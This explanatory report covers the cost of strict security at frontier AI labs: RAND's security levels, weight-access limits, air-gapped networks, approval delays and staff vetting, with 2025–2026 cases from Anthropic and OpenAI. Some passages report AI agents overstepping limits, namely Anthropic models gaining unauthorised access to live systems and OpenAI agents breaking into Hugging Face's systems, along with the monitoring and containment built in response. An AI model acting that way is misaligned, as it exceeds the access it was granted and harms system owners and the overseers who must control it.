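# Race pressure and the cost of strict security at frontier AI labs

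## What frontier labs protect, from whom, and why speed matters

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the best capability of the day. Their main product is a set of computer files and the know-how for making better ones, and a thief can copy both without removing anything. Criminals, competitors and foreign intelligence services have reasons to steal them. Labs can make theft much harder, but the strictest measures take up engineers' time, and a lab that slows down may fall behind rivals with weaker security.

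### Weights and algorithmic secrets

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, singled them out for protection because they combine all the expensive inputs to training: computing power, data and improvements in method. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By August 2025 the cost of the largest training runs was approaching $1 billion, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025).

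To run a stolen model, a thief who has the weights also needs computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and a skilled thief might infer the architecture from the weights. The stolen copy then runs without the lab's monitoring or restrictions. However, a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, and a transfer that large is easier for a lab to notice or block.

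Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train better or cheaper models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls them "algorithmic insights" and includes techniques from every stage of a model's life. Some concern training, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data. Others improve a model after its main training or make it cheaper to run. The gains from better methods are large. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that average rate, a company two years behind on methods alone would need about eight times the computing power for the same result.

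Stolen secrets help with every model the thief trains afterwards, provided it has the chips, data and engineers to use them, but they do not give it a working model. They are harder to guard than weights because the same training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in the heads of the people who wrote it, and because some of the most valuable ideas are short. Participants in a workshop for the RAND study said that an insight as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

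A competitor can therefore copy a lab's work in different ways:

- Theft of weights takes the finished model.
- Theft of algorithmic secrets takes the knowledge of how to build models.
- Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs, which copies capability without taking the weights.

RAND lists distillation as a route of attack. Distillation requires only the model's answers, so a lab that sells access to a model leaves this route at least partly open, however well it secures the model's weights.

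### The attackers and the five security levels

RAND's 2024 report also introduced the scale that most discussion of lab security now uses. The report draws on interviews with some thirty experts from government, the security industry and the labs, and lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It groups attackers by the resources behind a single operation and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

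| Level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate resources behind one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but start with access |
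| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

The attacker's budget grows a millionfold from the lowest security level in the table to the highest, while RAND becomes less confident in the defence. RAND says a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most of the operations in its row, but only that someone could plausibly claim the same for SL5. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable, and expected that a lab would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

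The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The scale is based on expert judgement rather than measured rates of break-in, and it is least certain where the measures are most burdensome. SL1 and SL2 amount to ordinary good practice. Hardening, which means raising a lab's security well above what its ordinary business requires, mainly involves the higher levels, where the measures begin to change how people work.

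In the 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to algorithmic secrets. They kept the same five classes of attacker and defined a parallel set of security levels, drawing on 20 experts and a list of 44 attack routes. Six of the routes are new, and several of those rely on people's ability to see, remember and repeat a secret, such as drawing it out in conversation, reading it over someone's shoulder or learning it from a former employee. The measures for protecting secrets add to those for weights, but a lab may aim for different levels for the two. For instance, it might protect its weights at SL4 and its secrets only at the second level if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

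### What the labs reach now

Outsiders cannot determine exactly which level a given lab has reached, as AI Frontiers acknowledges. The public evidence is limited to company statements, outside estimates and reports of security incidents. Google's documentation for its 2025 model Gemini 2.5 described the model's security as aligned with SL2. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts frontier companies broadly at SL3, which would mean reasonable protection against criminals and insiders but not against states. Both can be right, since the first is a company's description of its own model and the second is a later estimate for the whole industry, but neither is an independent audit.

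Labs are still adding protection. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the safeguards around its weights. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that number was typical of AI-driven searches across the industry. The figure is hard to interpret because it depends on how hard the company looked as well as how weak its systems were.

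In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and stole algorithmic secrets, in this case information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was giving only to selected users. The accounts of these three cases don't describe anyone copying a model's weights. But RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and pointed to press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

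### Lead and iteration speed

A lab's lead is the number of months a follower would need to match what the lab has now. Amodei estimates that only a few months often separate the leading American labs, and that Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

Iteration speed is how quickly a lab goes from an idea to an experiment, a result and the next idea. Small delays add up because the cycle repeats so often. If one round takes five days and a new approval step adds a sixth, the lab completes about 61 rounds a year instead of 73.

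A few months matter commercially because users and customers move to the best recent model, or at least the labs behave as though they do. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal "code red", which Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* describes as a response to Google's Gemini 3. That model had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5 on important benchmarks, and Google's Gemini app had reached 650 million monthly users. *AI Roundup 147* recounts that OpenAI reportedly shelved work on advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant to concentrate on ChatGPT. Google had declared its own "code red" three years earlier over the launch of ChatGPT.

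Anthropic has described facing the same pressure when it delayed releases. Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and that this had "real commercial consequences". In October 2026 he wrote that by withholding Mythos between February and June the company had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, quotes this remark and the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, which warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

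The prospectus is better evidence than Amodei's statement, because he has an interest in presenting his company's restraint as costly, while a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But the prospectus describes only a possibility and does not put a figure on it. It isn't clear that investors treated the six-week delay as a loss. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news, though an index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy regardless of the news.

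Speed also matters inside the lab, because new models help build their successors. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that AI already generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, and that Google's engineers used an internal assistant trained on the company's proprietary data. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* reports a more recent estimate by METR, an independent research group that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic's AI was advancing about twice as fast as a year before, partly because the company used AI tools. If that is right, a lab whose next model is late also goes without that model's help in the meantime, and the delay can grow.

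The same development makes theft more attractive, because a stolen model that can do research speeds up the thief's own programme. Labs use their newest models internally for months before release, so a thief who wants to catch up has to steal a model during that period, when few outsiders know it exists.

### Why a lab acting alone might spend too little

A common argument in the debate on lab security relies on these facts. AI Frontiers presents a version of it in terms of market failure. It has four premises, and the fourth draws on the other three.

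1. **Strict security costs speed.** Isolated networks, restricted access and approval steps slow down research and can put off recruits who are used to an open working culture. The development time, money and computing power that a lab gives up in this way are its security tax.
2. **Speed decides position.** With leads of a few months, a lab that pays the security tax while its rivals do not may fall behind them, and with its position go revenue and influence over how the technology develops.
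3. **Much of the harm from theft falls on others.** The lab loses the value of its investment. But if the stolen model can help someone attack banks or power grids, the victims are mostly people outside the lab. Economists call such an effect an externality: a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. The risks at issue are of this kind. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that models of the Mythos class could disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security.
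4. **So a lab acting alone spends too little on security.** It weighs the whole of the security tax against only its own share of the harm, and settles on less protection than would be best for everyone taken together.

Anthropic has written part of this reasoning into company policy. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommended measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It says it fears a market in which the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, but adds that this has not happened yet. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that protection at SL4 is now among the recommendations and that Anthropic has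 not lowered any protection already in place.

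## How strict security slows research and deployment

Security measures can slow a lab once or repeatedly. Building a shielded data centre or rewriting a research tool is a one-time project that takes money and engineers. Requiring a second person to approve changes adds a small delay to every one. Recurring delays slow iteration more, while one-time projects mostly determine how soon a lab can reach a given security level.

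The most detailed proposals come from RAND's two reports and a draft standard for SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote the draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data centre operators. Neither RAND nor the task force gives a figure for how much these rules would slow researchers, so any estimate has to be based on the rules themselves.

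### Restricting who can read the weights

At SL3, RAND recommends that a lab keep its weights in a few centrally managed places where employees can't freely copy them. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits what they can take out, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may copy them. Permissions expire unless renewed. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive, even for a routine purpose such as setting up a new data centre.

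Most employees would hardly notice these limits, because they can use a model without reading its weights. The limits slow people who study or modify the model, such as engineers tracing a fault in a training run and interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings. Those without access must ask a colleague who has it. Each request adds a delay, which grows as more researchers depend on the same few people.

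The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others considered such a small group unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND's report suggests giving researchers a safer way to work with the weights, so that fewer of them need direct access.

### Hardened interfaces and limits on outbound data

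A hardened interface lets researchers work with a model but makes it difficult to take the weights away. At SL3 RAND suggests several designs:

- **Approved functions.** The security team checks a fixed set of operations, such as sending text in and getting text back, or the steps needed for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).
- **Free code with limited output.** Researchers run any code they like next to the weights, but the system caps how much data leaves, for example at 1 gigabyte per person per month.
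- **An isolated room.** Researchers work without limits on a computer that has no outside connections, and guards make sure that no electronic device enters or leaves.

Approved functions are enough for standard work, but a researcher with an unusual idea has to wait for the security team to check a new function. The output cap avoids that wait. A one-gigabyte cap allows a great deal of text and results, but only a thousandth of a one-terabyte model. It is too small for exporting large recordings of a model's internal activity. The isolated room suits that work, but it costs more and is harder to provide for many people.

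To adopt this measure, a lab first has to rebuild its tools. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular debugging and interpretability software, give full access to the weights and so fit none of these designs. Once the new tools exist, researchers still have to plan what they take out, and they sometimes run out of quota.

At SL4, hardware enforces the limit, for instance through low-capacity cables, and the limit covers all traffic leaving a protected site. RAND gives 5% of the weights' size per year as an example and says that the right figure needs more research. Such a limit affects deployment as well as research. A site holding a 10-terabyte model, for example, could send out 500 gigabytes a year, or about 125 billion tokens at four bytes of text each. If the site served a million users, each would get roughly 260 words a day. The lab could compress the text, open more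 sites or choose a looser limit, but a product with hundreds of millions of users would need many sites.

The experts debated this measure heatedly. Some called it extremely useful and said it hardly disrupts legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to such work. The harm probably depends on whether the site serves a research team or the public.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest that labs stay under the limit by placing the systems that need the most data inside the protected zone, combining results before they leave it, and removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. For many experiments, researchers want only a summary. But a researcher who needs to read the reasoning to find out why an experiment failed must do so inside the zone.

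This approach depends on weights being far larger than the outputs people need. RAND warns that it may stop working if much smaller models gain capabilities that a thief could use to do harm.

### Two-person approval of code and access

At SL3, RAND requires at least two people to approve any update to sensitive code. Security staff must also review every sensitive action before it goes ahead, which RAND says may cause a significant delay. SL4 adds a minimum wait, for example 24 hours, between when someone proposes a change to the code used to access the weights and when it can be approved. The wait gives several people time to notice and block a malicious change. At SL5, nobody may work with the system alone.

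The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues applies the same principle to the building. Two people with the highest clearance must be present in a protected area at all times, and someone with that clearance must escort anyone without it. A technician who comes to replace a broken machine therefore takes up a cleared employee's time as well.

Each request takes time from both the reviewer and the person waiting. Software companies commonly have a second engineer review code, so a lab that already does this loses little time by making it compulsory. Waiting for a security specialist is likely to take longer, since a lab has few of them and many teams need them.

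A lab can save most of this time by applying the strictest rules to very little code. The 24-hour wait covers only the code that controls access to the weights, and such code should rarely change once it works. If a lab imposed the same wait on every experiment, a 20-hour research cycle would take 44 hours, and the number of cycles would fall by more than half. A lab can also save time by approving a program once and letting researchers run it many times with different settings.

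### Isolated or air-gapped networks

SL4 requires a lab to keep its weights on machines that are physically separate from the outside world except for a few controlled connections. For SL5, RAND expects training, and at least the research that needs direct access to the weights, to take place on an air-gapped network, which has no outside connections.

On an ordinary network, an engineer can download a software library or copy in a new dataset within minutes. On an isolated network, the engineer has to request each one. Under the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, all outside data stays in a separate staging area until automatic screening clears it, and people review what the screening flags. The standard also bars wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the area where researchers work, so they have to leave it to join a video call.

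Software is a further burden because at SL4 only vetted applications may run on devices with access. RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict review because they depend on so many outside components. The lab would have to either secure these platforms, which would take very significant effort, or build its own. Most of that work only has to be done once, but somebody must then maintain the lab's version while the rest of the field continues to use the public one.

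Repairs also take longer, because SL5 bars staff from connecting an outside device to fix a critical system, even while it is down. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* says that monitoring tools suited to an ordinary company may not keep up with the volume of data in AI computing, and that shutting down machines to contain a suspected break-in leaves expensive chips idle.

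Thiergart and colleagues divide the isolated network into zones to keep research moving. The most sensitive models sit in "weight enclaves", where only tested and digitally signed code may run. Researchers can't program interactively there, so they can't try a command, look at the result and adjust it. Elsewhere on the network, people and AI systems can run unreviewed code in confined environments. The network can extend to offices in other cities through encrypted links, so researchers don't all have to move to the data centre.

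This design keeps trial and error quick for experiments that do not use the most sensitive weights. Fine-tuning and interpretability research remain slow because they need those weights. Training that spreads one model across several data centres may also remain slow, since each enclave has to fit in one building and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange training updates this way once a day, but they list the problem as an open question and say such training may be infeasible.

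### Dividing research knowledge among teams

A lab cannot lock its algorithmic secrets in one place, so it protects them mainly by limiting who knows what. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this compartmentalisation and make it stricter at each security level. At the second level, the lab informally limits sensitive research to the teams that need it. At the third, it defines separate compartments, lists who belongs to each, and monitors information passing between them. At the fourth, the operating system enforces the boundaries, so even an administrator in one compartment can't open another's files.

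The main loss from compartmentalizing research is informal help between colleagues. A researcher whose training run fails can't describe the problem to someone outside the compartment, and may never learn that another team solved it a month ago. Two teams may use computing power to test the same failed idea. These losses recur, and they are hard for a lab to measure because it has no record of the conversations that security prevented.

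The fourth level also limits remote work to approved fixed locations, sets strict rules on foreign travel, and requires a review before employees publish. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict more sharply with productivity for secrets than for weights, because protecting secrets restricts much more of the working day.

The informal version imposes minimal operational burden, according to the study, and a lab could combine it with strict compartments for its few best ideas. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues caution that protecting a handful of "crown jewels" may not be enough, because important insights pass so easily from person to person. The lab would also have to recognise an important idea early, before many employees have discussed it.

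### Staff vetting

At SL3, RAND calls for background checks on all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or other sensitive systems. At SL4, people with direct access to the weights would go through a programme comparable to the US government's programme for staff who handle nuclear weapons.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues sorts all jobs into five levels of sensitivity. It would require every employee to fill in a private version of the US government's security clearance questionnaire. Employees at the two highest levels would also be interviewed, as would people who know them. The lab would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Employees with more access would have more obligations, ranging from reporting foreign contacts to giving notice of travel and accepting restrictions after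 leaving the job.

Vetting slows hiring and moves between projects, because a new researcher can't start on the most sensitive work until the checks are complete. It has little effect on experiments once the team is in place. The initial checks delay each hire once, and rescreening adds a smaller, recurring burden. Some candidates may also refuse the conditions or fail to qualify, and losing a strong researcher this way sets a lab back more than the time spent on paperwork. The draft leaves open how to screen people who are not US citizens and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois allow the monitoring it proposes.

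Sorting jobs into levels reduces the burden of vetting because the most intrusive checks apply only to a small group. The draft also allows provisional access during vetting, with extra controls. However, private vetting cannot fully replace a government clearance. Thiergart and colleagues describe it as inherently limited and say that labs may need government involvement to protect themselves against the most capable states.

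### Narrow permissions for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, such as writing code and running experiments. An agent with wide access to a lab's systems is like an employee with similar access, and Thiergart and colleagues class compromised or misaligned models as a distinct form of insider threat. Their first draft contains no measures specific to misaligned models, though they say later versions probably will. The first draft does require AI-run experiments to take place in confined environments with limited privileges, outside the weight enclaves.

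Narrow permissions also stop leaks between teams. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase might reveal one compartment's secrets to a user in another. At their fourth level, a lab may use only coding assistants that run locally. A frontier lab can meet this rule with its own models, but the assistants then use protected computing capacity that would otherwise be available to researchers.

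An agent is most useful when it can search all of a lab's code, fix a fault that crosses several teams' work, or install a missing tool without asking. With narrow permissions, it has to stop each time until a person or an automatic system grants access. After the initial work of defining the permissions, the lab loses time to each interruption. It can avoid many of these interruptions by letting the agent act freely inside a sealed environment and checking only what goes in and out.

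### An approval delay, worked through

Suppose, for illustration, that a research cycle takes 20 hours from idea to result, and a new security rule adds a two-hour wait for approval. Each cycle now takes 22 hours, so a researcher completes about 9% fewer in the same time. If progress is proportional to the number of cycles, six months of work takes 6.6 months.

If a work cycle takes *T* hours and a security approval adds *d* hours, the share of cycles lost is *d* / (*T* + *d*). The approval takes the same time however fast the work is, so the share lost grows as cycles get shorter. With a two-hour approval, an agent that needs one hour per cycle would need three, and would lose two thirds of its cycles.

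| Case | Average time per cycle | Cycles lost | Six months of work takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-hour cycle, two-hour approval each time | 22 hours | 9% | 6.6 months |
| 1-hour cycle, two-hour approval each time | 3 hours | 67% | 18 months |
| 1-hour cycle, one two-hour approval for every 20 cycles | 1.1 hours | 9% | 6.6 months |
| 1-hour cycle, one-minute automatic check each time | 1 hour 1 minute | 2% | 6.1 months |

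The calculation assumes that work stops during the wait, but a researcher can turn to another project, and an agent can prepare several experiments at once. Computing power may also be the real bottleneck. If experiments already queue for chips for longer than two hours, someone can approve them while they queue, and the rule adds almost no delay. A lab with enough approved work in reserve keeps its chips busy even if a single request is delayed or refused. These remedies help less when each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

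Automated research also multiplies the number of requests. If a lab runs 100 lines of research day and night on 20-hour cycles, with one request per cycle, it generates 120 requests a day. At ten minutes each, the reviews take 20 hours, which is work for two or three people. If agents shorten the cycle to one hour, the lab would have to review 2,400 requests a day to keep up. That would take 400 hours, or 50 people on eight-hour shifts. Some would have to work at night, because evening requests would otherwise wait until morning.

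Batching approvals solves the problem when the experiments are alike and a person can judge them as a group. A reviewer might approve a dataset, a computing budget and a confined environment, then let the agent run any experiment within those limits for a day. But if the agent can propose experiments outside the limits only after seeing each result, the reviewer has to assess those proposals one at a time.

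Automatic checks work for rules that a machine can test reliably, such as whether a program carries a valid signature or how much data leaves a zone. They work less well when a decision requires judging someone's intentions. Thiergart and colleagues describe detecting manipulated data and code as an unsolved research problem and say that the best available defences fall short against sophisticated attackers. Requiring human approval for a rare and irreversible step, such as copying the weights, causes little delay because the step seldom happens. It would be a mistake to require the same approval for thousands of small actions inside a confined environment, because the delays would add up.

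### What RAND says about the cost of SL4 and SL5

RAND does not estimate the overall cost of either level or the research time lost, but it says SL4 demands "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the levels below. A lab at SL4 would have a security team of about 100 people or more, including at least ten with practical experience of dealing with capable state attackers. The team could veto decisions about products, networks and the workplace, even commercially important ones, and the lab would consistently put security before speed.

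SL4 also affects where a lab can work. Standard cloud services probably can't meet its requirements for storing weights, although a more specialised service might. SL4 also moves most of the important protections from software into hardware, so a lab may have to change how it sets up its data centres.

Some of the work for SL5 may take years, according to a RAND report. The work is hardest for models that serve customers, because an air-gapped network can't answer requests from the internet. The report recommends developing special hardware that holds the weights and runs the model but can't release the weights. RAND knew of no existing version and left open how much flexibility such hardware could offer for training and for adding capacity quickly. It generally advises labs to complete one level before investing in the next, but it advises labs in a hurry to start early on the parts of the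 higher levels that take longest.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that the constraints of protecting algorithmic secrets become noticeable at the third level and are likely to fundamentally change how an organisation operates at the fourth and fifth. In RAND's 2024 interviews, the SL4 and SL5 measures expected to do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture were also the most controversial, and estimates of their benefits and downsides varied widely. Neither report shows how many months SL4 would set a lab back, and neither supports the claim that the burden is prohibitive any better than the claim that it is modest.

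### Preparing for SL5 without paying the full cost now

The SL5 Task Force wants labs to take on the one-off burdens early and postpone the recurring ones. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described a group of about 40 people who wanted to give American labs the option of SL5 within three years. By March 2026 the task force had a technical group of 100 and a more specific aim, which was for a lab to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch to it within six months of deciding to do so.

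The first draft therefore covers only what a lab can't arrange quickly. Secure buildings take years to plan and construct. Chips need new security features, which manufacturers must include before they finalise a design. Thiergart and colleagues find that current commercial chips still fall short. A lab that prepares these things early spends money sooner, but it can keep its everyday rules loose and let researchers work as they're used to until the threat justifies tighter rules.

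The SL5 network has no parts that the public can reach, and it is intended mainly for a lab close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that such a lab would get more value from using its model for internal research than from selling it to customers. The lab could still sell less capable models from an ordinary network. A lab that depends on selling its newest model would have to give up much of its revenue under this design or wait for the special hardware.

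Other proposals would spread the preparation more widely. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, says action is needed on hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations. Securing the software alone is a huge task because the leading labs' codebases can run to billions of lines, and the institute wants US security agencies to help audit for software attacks. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology, whose chief executive co-leads the task force, says that combining SL5 with productivity and national competitiveness requires unprecedented coordination across the industry and with governments.

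No published test yet shows how well researchers would work in such a system. The SL5 team is now building mock data centres with frontier labs, according to a staff profile at MATS, and these could give a first indication. The six-month switch is also still a goal. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the present path, AI will probably automate AI research before any lab reaches SL5. A lab that decided to switch then would introduce its strictest checks just when its agents were running experiments fastest.

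## How large the slowdown is: evidence from the labs

Since early 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have delayed training runs and releases, moved engineers to security work and restricted access to research, in most cases giving a reason. These episodes are the closest we have to a measurement of how much strict security slows a lab down. Outside estimates put frontier labs at about SL3, so the episodes probably show only part of the slowdown that reaching SL4 or SL5 would cause.

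### The security tax in months of lead

Strict security takes time, money and computing power, but in a race the loss that matters is a lab's lead over its rivals. The security tax, measured in months, is the lead a lab would have had with ordinary security minus the lead it has, assuming its rivals behaved the same way in both cases. If a lab is four months ahead of its nearest rival and would be five months ahead without its isolated networks and approval steps, its security tax is one month. Nobody can observe the five-month lead directly, so every figure for the tax depends on a guess about how fast the lab would otherwise have moved.

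Spending is easier to observe, but it is a poor guide to how much of its lead a lab loses. Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to the blogger TheZvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A lab with that much money could spend a billion dollars on secure buildings without delaying any model's training, but it could not recover a month that its best researchers had spent waiting for approvals.

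Staff numbers are also a weak measure of the slowdown. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, so 150 people is just under 3% of its workforce, but the effect of moving them on the company's lead depends on who they are. Moving product engineers off new features may reduce sales without delaying the next model, while moving a few senior researchers off a training project may delay the whole run.

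### Anthropic's delayed training run

In the best-documented case, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and main stage of training, for its next frontier model. The company disclosed the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, which carries a Reuters report, puts the delay at more than a month. The only reason the article gives is that Anthropic wanted to strengthen safeguards against the theft of model weights and intellectual property.

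On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay, to give Anthropic time to work on alignment (making a model behave in line with human values and intentions) as well as security. Pretraining would start in January 2027 instead of November 2026, at least six weeks late. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

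The October figure of more than a month is therefore better evidence of the delay caused by preventing theft, because it covers only that purpose. The six weeks announced in November cover both purposes, and Anthropic has not said how much of that time went to each.

Critics doubt that Anthropic gave anything up. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reproduces a post on X accusing the company of missing its schedule and presenting the failure as restraint. Tech Trenches makes the more careful objection that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. A training run can also be delayed for several reasons at once. If the data or the chips would not have been ready until January anyway, the security work caused no delay, even if Anthropic did all of it. Outsiders can't rule this out without the internal schedule.

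The six weeks may also leave out a later slowdown. Mathur reports that Anthropic is replacing outside software with its own versions and plans to move more research into restricted computing clusters to protect its algorithmic secrets. Replacing the software is largely a one-time project, but working inside the clusters will slow experiments slightly for as long as the rules last, and those delays won't show up in the start dates of training runs.

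### Engineers moved to security work

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams earlier in 2026. Anthropic also gave pretraining researchers safeguard and security work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before it could finish this work.

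The company disclosed these moves at the end of August, when it also reported on incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes the move of the 150 engineers as temporary and places it in an earlier company-wide security push, which suggests that it was not a response to those incidents.

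In November Amodei announced further transfers of staff to alignment, monitoring and safeguards as well as security. Dozens of technical employees had already moved, mainly from pretraining, inference (running trained models) and reinforcement learning (a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards). More than 100 others were to follow, including some senior technical leaders.

These transfers probably reduced Anthropic's lead more than the move of the 150 product engineers, because they took people who had been building models. Neither figure can be converted into months of lost lead, because Anthropic has not published how long the product engineers were away or what the researchers would otherwise have finished. A lab that diverts people from a project with spare staff loses little, and may even gain if the security work removes faults that would later have stopped a training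 run.

### OpenAI's access limits and pauses

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened security after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a competing model in January. Employees could discuss some projects only with colleagues who had been given access to them. OpenAI also kept some of its technology on offline computers, required fingerprint checks for certain rooms and blocked unapproved internet connections.

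These measures were meant to prevent theft, and several resemble what RAND recommends for SL3 and above. They also regularly take up researchers' time, since researchers have to check who is cleared before asking for help. OpenAI has not published an estimate of the time lost. It continued to release frontier models afterwards, so the delay was evidently manageable, though it could still have amounted to weeks.

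The pauses of August 2026 had a different cause. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack capability in OpenAI's risk policy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both as reasons to strengthen the company's monitoring, alignment and containment.

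OpenAI paused the parts of its Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements, but said it would eventually release the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first time a frontier lab had publicly held back a model over cyber risks. Later that month, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

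Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view that labs should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards instead of fixing a delay in advance. This approach is sensible for safety, but it makes the tax hard to predict, because a lab that stops until it meets a standard doesn't know beforehand how long that will take.

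OpenAI says its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the inference it monitors, according to the journalist Alex Heath (2026). At that rate, a lab that had a fixed amount of computing power and monitored every agent could run about 17% fewer agents. Six months of work that depended entirely on those agents would then take 7.2 months. The real loss is smaller, because OpenAI does not monitor all its internal inference in this way and agents are not the only limit on research.

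### How much of the cost is for protection against theft

Most of these cases mix several kinds of work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* separates security, which it defines as preventing theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models, from alignment and from safeguards against dangerous use. Containment, which keeps a lab's own agents out of systems they should not touch, is another kind of work. Only protection against theft counts toward the security tax as this debate uses the term.

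| Case | What the lab gave up | Stated purpose | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Free discussion and open access inside the lab | Theft | Financial Times |
| Anthropic, disclosed August 2026 | The usual work of about 150 product engineers and some pretraining researchers; new product features | Security, reliability, privacy and safeguards | Axios, eSecurity Planet |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Parts of the Astra work, some reinforcement learning, and extra computing power | Monitoring, alignment and containment | OpenAI, Axios, Heath |
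| Anthropic, prospectus of October 2026 | More than a month before pretraining | Theft | NDTV |
| Anthropic, essay of November 2026 | At least six weeks before pretraining (the same delay) | Theft and alignment | WPXI, Mathur |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | The usual work of dozens of technical staff, then more than 100 others | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | Mathur |

Other delays do not belong in the table. In February 2025 Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for almost a week before release because staff feared it could help people make biological weapons. Amodei called the decision painful, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying a Bloomberg report. The case shows that even a few days can be hard on a lab under competitive pressure, but the concern was misuse by customers. In 2026 Anthropic paused some reinforcement learning environments for containment.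 The company told Axios it needed the time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed environments in which agents run.

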